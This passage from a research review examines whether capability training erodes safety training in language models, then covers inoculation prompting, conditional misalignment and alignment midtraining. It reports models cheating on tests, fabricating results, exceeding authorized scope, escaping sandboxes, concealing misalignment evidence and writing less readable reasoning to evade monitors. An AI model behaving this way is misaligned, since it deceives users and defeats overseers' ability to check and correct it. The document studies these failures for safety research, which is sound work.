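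*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar side effect from training o3 and o4-mini against scheming. The training cut scheming by a factor of about 30, but the models also became more aware of their situation.

The observation closest to erosion appears only in a footnote, in the copy of the study on OpenAI's alignment blog. The researchers write that they also saw more reasoning about the reward process after giving additional capability training to models that had already had safety training, and that they haven't investigated it in depth. Erosion would happen in this order, and the observation is consistent with the reader's guess that further RL brings the drive back. But the footnote gives no figures, and it concerns what the models wrote, so it doesn't show that they refused less or cheated more.

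Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. In recent samples of traffic, the researchers found it in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any of those cases. These rates are probably too low, because they include only reasoning that an automatic filter flagged and a person then confirmed. They also come from newer models than o3, so they are weak evidence of how often o3 would have metagamed.

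### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The other evidence from developers in 2026 comes mostly from release reports. These compare a finished model with an older one, without a checkpoint from just before the capability RL or a control copy, so a bad result could come from any part of the training. They still show how common the misbehaviour is in models that people use and what developers can detect.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, is the clearest case of cheating. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, above 270 hours when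 it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

Sol cheated in METR's tests at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put an exploit in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest informative tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every attempt on them. The reweighting formula predicts something like this, because cheats make up more of the successes on hard tasks. However, METR measured the finished model, and a model that has never been rewarded for cheating might also look for a way around a task it can't do.

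According to R&D World, which quotes the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating on tasks and fabricated research results in that document, the safety report it published with the model. Metagaming also appeared again, as METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

METR was partly reassured. Sol's faults were overt, OpenAI's monitoring had caught them, and OpenAI avoided training against the chain of thought because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that if OpenAI can detect ordinary cheating, it would probably detect something worse. But METR also said it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to evade detection. One of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR already involved an attempt to get another copy of the model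 to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

It also warns that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts affect how often a model cheats. That makes releases harder to compare, and so does growing ability. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, argues that more capable agents may be better at finding complex exploits that are harder to monitor. A model could therefore cheat more often than its predecessor without being more willing to, because it finds more ways to do it. Separating willingness from ability would take a test in which both models know about the same loophole and can use it equally well.

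### Better scores and less readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is close to the case METR described. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra respects security boundaries and the limits of its task better than Sol, and is harder to jailbreak. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes sabotage a task or underperform without being caught.

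According to system card figures reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra complied with instructions to change how it reasoned in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks had no written reasoning. OpenAI also saw "oversight gaming", a form of metagaming in which the model reasons about how someone is evaluating it and acts in a way that could undermine the evaluation.

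The drop in flags is probably at least partly real progress. OpenAI found the weakness mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, which isn't evidence that it does so unprompted. But if the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, a model that writes less about its intentions will get fewer flags for the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much safer Astra is.

Astra was worse than Sol at staying within its authorized scope in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though it was better in OpenAI's own tests. The institute gave the models simulated cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, Financial Express reports. Astra often recognized the limits in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, but it did so much less when the instructions stated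 that anything unlisted was out of scope. Part of the gap between the models may be due to ability, since completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness.

It's hard to attribute any of this to RL because OpenAI changed so much between the two models. Its overview lists alignment changes from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. The architecture reportedly changed too. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as using looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly before each token, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take the design further, and didn't necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Still, a change in how readable the reasoning is could come from the architecture, the RL or the safety training.

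### A model that OpenAI held back

At the end of September 2026, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot*, 2026). She said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

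Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the new ChatGPT model to work more independently and not to give up easily at an obstacle. In tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some safety measures.

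A persistent model will sometimes meet an obstacle that someone put there on purpose, such as a permission it doesn't have. The search agents that Yang and colleagues trained showed a milder version of this persistence. The GPT-6.1 Astra case fits the idea that training for persistence weakens respect for limits, but it involves only one pair of releases, and the reports don't separate the effect of this training from that of other differences between them.

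OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, according to Origo. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well on a related measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested many models for reward hacking on 25 scenarios, and Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each had a rate of 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, hacked in 62.8% of cases, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, in 50.9%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures.

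All of these models have probably been through long capability RL. If so, that training alone doesn't determine how much a finished model cheats, and the developer's other choices must matter a great deal. The tests don't show what those choices were. Some companies may have cleaned their environments better, and others may have added more safety training afterwards. A model might also recognize a familiar kind of test.

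### Anthropic's falling rates and rising suspicion

Anthropic's releases also show less cheating over time. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on tasks with no honest solution. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases with no special instruction and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of cases without the instruction and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of those cases without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

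Later system cards report on a similar behaviour. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Anthropic also measured how often a model treated an audit scenario as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects those figures. The table shows both measures, with the models in order of release.

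| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but escaped the sandbox less than a tenth as often, as the first column shows. This is evidence against the idea that every round of capability training makes a model less safe. The second column makes the improvement harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

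Suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Escapes fell by the largest proportion between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while awareness barely changed. Awareness rose most with Mythos 5.2, but escapes barely changed. The two measures come from different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Unlike reading the chain of thought, Anthropic's measure of awareness can in principle catch suspicion that the model never writes down, which the researchers on o3 couldn't do for the log scenario. An investigator model with tools for inspecting the network's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the evidence connects the awareness to an action. However, cheema complains that Anthropic's report offers little on how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic could test this by suppressing the awareness inside the model, rerunning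 the same scenarios and seeing whether the escapes return.

The newest models have mixed results on refusals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In multi-turn conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so part of the drop in refusals may reflect a choice to refuse less overall. Developers who reduce needless refusals usually lose some necessary ones too, even without any erosion from RL. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's analysis of the Mythos 5.2 system card, also notes some slippage on harmlessness scores, though he thought most were still very high and that the grading criteria were sometimes wrong.

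### Misbehaviour outside the test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth incident. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

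Outcome-based reward could encourage both, since it depends on whether the model finishes the task and not on how. The o3 checkpoint that dismissed human review as a bluff was reasoning in a similar way. But the models in these incidents were running without some of their usual safeguards, and one was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It's also unclear from the incidents which stage of training caused the fault.

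Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found no other incident as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This is a good way to find other break-ins, but it isn't designed to find a model that cheats inside a closed coding environment, so it provides little evidence about how often Anthropic's RL rewards cheating.

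Because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", but considers it only "somewhat" likely that the company's training processes didn't produce unknown pervasive misalignment. The stronger conclusion also rests on other evidence, such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that the greater abilities of Mythos 5.2 weaken the part of the argument based on those tests, but says its conclusions still hold.

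Outsiders can't tell by testing the finished model whether a developer's training has removed a fault or only the evidence of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes a way to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. In Sol's case, METR concluded that checking this would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

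## Inoculation prompting and what it leaves behind

A developer who can't close every loophole in the training tasks can change the prompts instead. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes it before deployment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started using the method in Claude's training. In the paper's experiments, though, inoculated models that seemed well behaved in ordinary tests misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction.

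### What the developer does

The median task can again serve as an example, with a checker that accepts a program that exits before the first test. With inoculation, the developer requests the function as usual but adds a line to the prompt like the one Jose and Stastny used, stating that passing the tests was the model's only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model answers these prompts, and RL then makes the passing answers more probable after prompts that contain the line. The rest of the training stays the same. Users' prompts don't contain the line, and the developer hopes that without it the model will behave as if it had never learned to cheat.

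In supervised fine-tuning the answers already exist, so the developer only edits the prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took coding answers that hardcoded the expected output and changed only the prompts, so that they asked for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs.

The developer may want the model to stop cheating once the instruction is gone, or may only want to stop the cheating from spreading into emergent misalignment. An instruction can achieve one of these without the other.

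### The first experiments

Two groups published the method in October 2025 after discovering that they were testing the same idea. Both used only SFT. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a toy experiment in which they trained GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated chat prompts in English but still often used capitals. They also trained a model on a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

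They then studied emergent misalignment, using three datasets that cause it: insecure code, the School of Reward Hacks examples, and a new set of answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. They tested the models on eight open questions, with 100 answers to each, over three training runs. A single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost completely removed the wider misalignment in all three cases. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect across three models with 6.9 billion weights, where strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

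Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. They suggest that because the prompt described malice in general, it targeted the spread of malice beyond code but didn't address the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

Wichers and colleagues tried to reduce the cheating itself. They trained Qwen 2 7B on Python problems in which every example answer was a cheat, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. All four inoculation prompts reduced cheating compared with ordinary training, and with two of them the model solved more problems correctly than it had before this training. It apparently learned code syntax and instruction-following from the cheats without learning to cheat.

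Inoculation prompts worked less consistently on other faults. Llama 3 8B learned to give restaurant reviews higher scores for mentioning ambience, and the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost as a result. Gemma 2B learned to agree with users about maths, and most prompts stating that the user was right reduced its agreement with wrong answers. Four of five prompts made a model trained on rude Reddit replies less abusive.

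The result on sycophancy may be weaker than it looks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths benchmark to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. To do that, a model has to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with the wrong one.

### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues use the persona account to suggest why the instruction works. When a model trains on insecure code that nobody asked for, it can make that code more probable by becoming the sort of character who would write it. If the prompt already says that the assistant is malicious, the code is no longer surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's character in general.

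Wichers and colleagues turn a similar idea into an equation. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The start model is $M_0$, the trained model is $M_s$, the ordinary prompt is $C_0$ and the prompt with the instruction is $C_s$. Suppose training continues until the model shows the trait at the level the training signal rewards, $T^*$. Then

$$T(M_s,C_0)-T(M_0,C_0)=k\,\big(T^*-T(M_0,C_s)\big)$$

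The bracketed term is the change training still has to make when the instruction is present, and $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose the start model cheats on 5% of ordinary prompts, the training signal pushes cheating to 95%, and $k=1$. If the instruction makes the start model cheat half the time, training adds 45 points and the model ends up cheating on 50% of ordinary prompts. If the instruction makes it cheat 95% of the time before training, training adds nothing and the rate on ordinary prompts stays at 5%. The best instruction is therefore the one that most strongly elicits the fault before training. Wichers and colleagues found that this rule worked fairly well. The correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the fault and how well it inoculated was 0.57 for cheating and for agreeing with users, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90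 for the restaurant reviews.

On the newer view of inoculation prompting, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". A more intuitive explanation is that permission keeps the model obedient because cheating no longer breaks its instructions. In a discussion of the paper on *Inoculation prompting*, someone who appears to have worked on the project calls this the original theory and rejects it.

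The equation also allows a less reassuring explanation. Suppose the instruction elicits nothing, but $k$ is only 0.1 because the model ties what it learns to the training prompt. Cheating on ordinary prompts then rises by just 9 points, to 14%, even though the instruction hasn't explained the cheating away. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and found that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a trait from appearing in contexts without that prompt. Conditionalization also holds back traits the developer wants, since the model ties those to the prompt too.

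Instructions that describe the fault work better than unrelated fixed instructions, which conditionalization alone would not predict. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely matched a successful prompt but didn't mention flawed code, and it didn't reduce emergent misalignment. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so what the model associates with the words matters. Similar training about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

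Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary with the experiment. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of the benefit comes from conditionalization. They also varied the wording of the instruction across examples so that the model couldn't learn to rely on a fixed phrase. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that this sometimes recovered the wanted traits but often made the method much worse at suppressing the unwanted ones.

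### Results under reinforcement learning

The October 2025 papers did not test inoculation prompting in RL, but Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking did. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that study. Anthropic also tried rewriting finished episodes so that the prompt permitted hacking, then fine-tuning on them. Some misalignment remained after this fine-tuning, especially in tests with agents.

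The wording that works also seems to depend on whether the model being trained wrote the answers itself. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen points out that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's RL, while he and his co-authors on the Wichers paper needed instructions that described the exact misbehaviour. He suspects a simple mechanical reason. Plausibly, when the model writes its own answers, the instruction helps cause any cheat it produces, and so accounts for it. A ready-made answer may contain a cheat that a general instruction would never have led the model to write.

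Jose and Stastny provide the clearest outside support for the RL result. They found that models that learned to hack under inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. But there was little misalignment to prevent, because even the models that hacked without inoculation became only modestly more misaligned than the original Llama. One of the inoculation prompts also worked unreliably on a version of Llama first trained on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable, even though the prompt made the same point.

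Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained Olmo 7B six times, each with a different addition to the prompt, ranging from forbidding hacks to asking for them. The model learned to hack in every run. On the two scenarios where it could blackmail or frame someone, misalignment was highest in the runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But they did only one run per prompt, misalignment rates were low on most tests, and the error bars were wide. They also used a KL penalty, which may itself reduce emergent misalignment. Their experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, and the apparent harm could be chance.

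These studies mostly tested whether cheating spreads, while Khalifa and colleagues measured the cheating itself. Their model cheated on nearly 100% of the number puzzles with the inoculation prompt, and the cheating almost disappeared without it. That would satisfy a developer who only wants honest puzzle-solving in deployment, but the model has fully retained its tendency to cheat when given the prompt.

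The equation predicts the high cheating rate with the prompt under either mechanism, because training continues until the model cheats as much as the reward allows. The low rate without the prompt is harder to interpret. If the prompt already made the model cheat almost every time before RL, RL could add little cheating. If the prompt elicited only occasional cheating at that point, the cheating that RL added must have become conditional on the prompt.

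### Prompts that bring the misbehaviour back

Tan and colleagues had already seen that some prompts could revive the misalignment, including one that told the model it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues investigated this much further, and use the term "conditional misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt shares something with the training context.

They used the same recipe, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt in every example, and repeated the training eight times. They then asked the eight open questions under a range of system prompts. The misalignment returned under the training prompt, unsurprisingly, since that prompt asks for malice. It also returned under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and was especially common when the prompt encouraged the model to be politically incorrect.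 The highest rate was 31%. The innocent prompts didn't have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all had the same unusual formatting instruction. A model trained on this data without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that formatting. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of them. Four never gave the name without a system prompt, and three gave it at most 1% of the time.

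When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the nine models gave the name almost every time, about three times as often as the models with no inoculation. Some also gave it at substantial rates when the prompt said "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a lot between training runs. With the "be funny" prompt, some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time.

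These models seem to have tied the persona partly to the form of the sentence, since a model that had learned the instruction's meaning wouldn't respond the same way to its opposite. This is awkward for developers, because the natural safeguard against cheating is a deployment prompt that forbids it, and that prompt may share many words with the training prompt that permitted cheating.

The effect on broader misbehaviour was much smaller than the effect on the name. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time, while inoculated models did so 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. A second inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, worked better. It suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the name back. This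 suggests that a more precise instruction can leave fewer triggers, though Dubiński and colleagues warn against generalising from two prompts.

Training can leave a trigger even when the user's request gives a plausible reason for the bad behavior. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code for users who say they need it for teaching doesn't become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with questions set inside a similar classroom request. The GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. The GPT-4o version barely changed.

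### Training closer to real RL

All of these models learned from answers that another model or a person had written. In RL, the model instead learns from its own attempts (on-policy training) and usually reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested each of these features separately, but still used SFT.

The dataset consisted of trivia questions with confidently wrong answers. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and to be truthful about everything else. To approximate on-policy training, a model wrote its own wrong answers under this prompt and was then trained on them. Training a model on exactly what it would say anyway teaches it almost nothing, so all answers containing a word that began with "a" were discarded. The table shows how often the two trained models, which had differently worded prompts, gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions when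 the exact inoculation prompt was present.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B after reasoning, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

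Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers removed the misalignment under prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt or had the opposite meaning, but the exact prompt still triggered it. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across a wider range of datasets for DeepSeek and Qwen, conditional misalignment grew as the training answers became less probable for the model being trained. This fits the idea that less probable answers change the model more.

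Dubiński and colleagues suggest that written reasoning works as a longer inoculation. If the model writes that the user wants a wrong answer and then gives one, the wrong answer needs no further explanation. The last two rows of the table support this only weakly. Most of the improvement, from 18.4% to 6.3%, came without any reasoning in the training data, and including reasoning lowered the rate by only another 3.2 points. The format of the answers, or some other difference in how Qwen wrote them, must account for the larger drop.

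These results help explain why inoculation looked so good in Anthropic's RL. The model there learned from its own attempts, reasoned throughout, and was tested without the inoculation prompt, so the tests wouldn't have shown what happens when the prompt returns. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be easier to excuse than insecure code or a Nazi persona, because the model associates it less strongly with evil. They point out that the persona came back almost 100% of the time, compared with up to 31% for the insecure-code misalignment and 11.6% for the trivia misalignment. But the first figure counts how often the model called itself Hitler, and the others count misaligned answers. The persona models gave misaligned answers only 13% of the time, so the order changes when all three are compared on that measure.

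None of these experiments used RL. They show that inoculation can leave conditional misalignment and that two ingredients of RL reduce it. They don't show how much would remain after an RL run with thousands of updates.

### What it costs to use

The most direct drawback of inoculation in RL is that the instruction can speed up the cheating it is meant to contain. Jose and Stastny mention this drawback, and Golechha and colleagues saw it happen, as their model learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked it to. This follows from the reweighting formula, because an instruction that raises cheating from 5% to 50% of attempts gives RL ten times as much cheating to reinforce. The model then gets less practice at solving tasks it could have solved honestly. Inoculation may therefore leave the model less skilled, even if its character is unharmed.

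Dubiński and colleagues describe an alternative called recontextualization that tries to avoid this. The model first answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and the developer then trains on those answers as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. The model produces fewer cheats to learn from, and it learns not to take advantage of permission. However, the model wrote each answer under a different prompt from the one used in training, and Mallen blames this kind of mismatch for the poor results of general instructions.

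Outside RL, the developer usually has to know the fault in advance and describe it well, because small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the maths experiment by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than prompts that only mentioned being evil. A developer can use the elicitation test to discard poor prompts, but the test requires a way to measure the fault, which may not exist for subtle faults.

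Earlier safety training can interfere with inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes replacing the prompt with a small set of added weights, reports in its appendix that inoculation prompts often failed to make the start model show the fault, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The equation implies that inoculation gives little protection to a model that refuses to follow the prompt.

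An instruction can also suppress a trait the developer wanted the model to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief, and an instruction to be brief let it learn only the playfulness. When they trained it on answers that were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented it from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction elicited both.

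Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, cheated more when asked to and complied with more harmful requests than a copy trained on the same cheats without inoculation. For at least some models, a developer using inoculation would therefore lose some refusals in exchange for less spread of cheating. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

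Early results also suggested that the protection weakens as training gets longer, perhaps because the model gradually comes to interpret the instruction differently. The coding runs lasted only 50 to 200 steps, far fewer than a full RL stage, so they don't show whether the instruction would still work at the end of one.

Evaluation-conditioned training, a variant from August 2026, labels the strength of the evaluation instead of permitting the misbehaviour. In principle, developers then don't need to guess which cheat the model will find, since a label such as "weak checker" covers all of them. But the label is still a regular feature of the training prompts, so the model could tie its cheating to it in the same way. The model could also learn to adjust its behaviour to how closely someone is checking, which would be worrying in a model already prone to metagaming.

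### Reading a clean test after inoculation

Suppose an inoculated model answers each of the eight open questions 100 times, and none of the 800 answers is misaligned. The true rate of misaligned answers to those questions under that system prompt is then probably below about 0.4%. This is useful to know because most users' prompts look more like the test than like the inoculation prompt. It also shows that training did not make the model's character worse everywhere, whereas ordinary training on the same data often does.

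A model that passes a safety test may still have misbehaviour that another prompt would trigger. GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong trivia answers would have passed such a test under several system prompts and failed under one. Developers can at least look for this failure, because they wrote the inoculation prompt. A fair test would repeat every evaluation with the exact instruction, rewordings of it, its opposite, and the system prompts and file layouts from the training environments. A clean result on all of these would still leave some risk, because some of the triggers Dubiński and colleagues found had only a few words in common with the training prompt.

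Conditional misalignment can also remain after other repairs. Dubiński and colleagues found it after diluting bad data with good data, and after further training on benign conversations.

How much this matters depends on where the developer deploys the model. A chatbot that answers cooking questions may rarely see anything resembling its RL environments, but a coding agent constantly works with test files, often under instructions to make the tests pass. Those instructions are roughly the same as Jose and Stastny's inoculation prompt.

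## Safety training placed before capability training

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to write prompts for every training run that might teach the model bad behavior. A more ambitious plan is to teach the model good values before that training begins, so that they shape what it learns later. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 already put their safety data before RL, but that data mostly teaches the model to refuse requests. The newer methods try to change what the model expects an AI to be like. Several groups tested them in 2026 and found clear gains after light post-training, but the gains were much less reliable when the later training was heavier or pushed the model toward different behavior.

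### Teaching through documents

Alignment midtraining takes place between pretraining and post-training. Its documents resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as news articles, textbook chapters and short stories, and involve no user or assistant. It uses synthetic document finetuning, a more general technique that researchers have used to make models act as if they believed various propositions, including false ones.

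*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe. The developer writes a short specification of the fact, rule or motive that the model should learn, and a language model expands it into many documents of different types for different audiences. The developer mixes these with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, partly to keep the model from forgetting what it knew.

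*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. The researchers suspect that a model in a situation its safety training never covered falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In a staged scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Training on documents in which AIs in general behave well should therefore help when the model isn't fully acting as Claude.

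The format of the training text seems to matter too. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote their documents as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers, then trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents remembered the content better and made up less, possibly because the chats also taught the other models that the assistant invents things when asked about itself.

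### Gains after light post-training

The first controlled test came from Geodesic Research, a safety research group, in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. In another, the synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving. A third version had most text about AI filtered out.

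The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents for each article-based question, so those questions closely resemble the training text. They generated none for the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
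|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI content filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped far more than the bad ones hurt, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. But the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to guessing between two options. The documents may have given the model a preference where it barely had one, which is probably easier than changing an existing one.

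All four models then went through SFT and DPO with Olmo 3's data. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could try this on an existing base model. Training on the documents lowered the average score across seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

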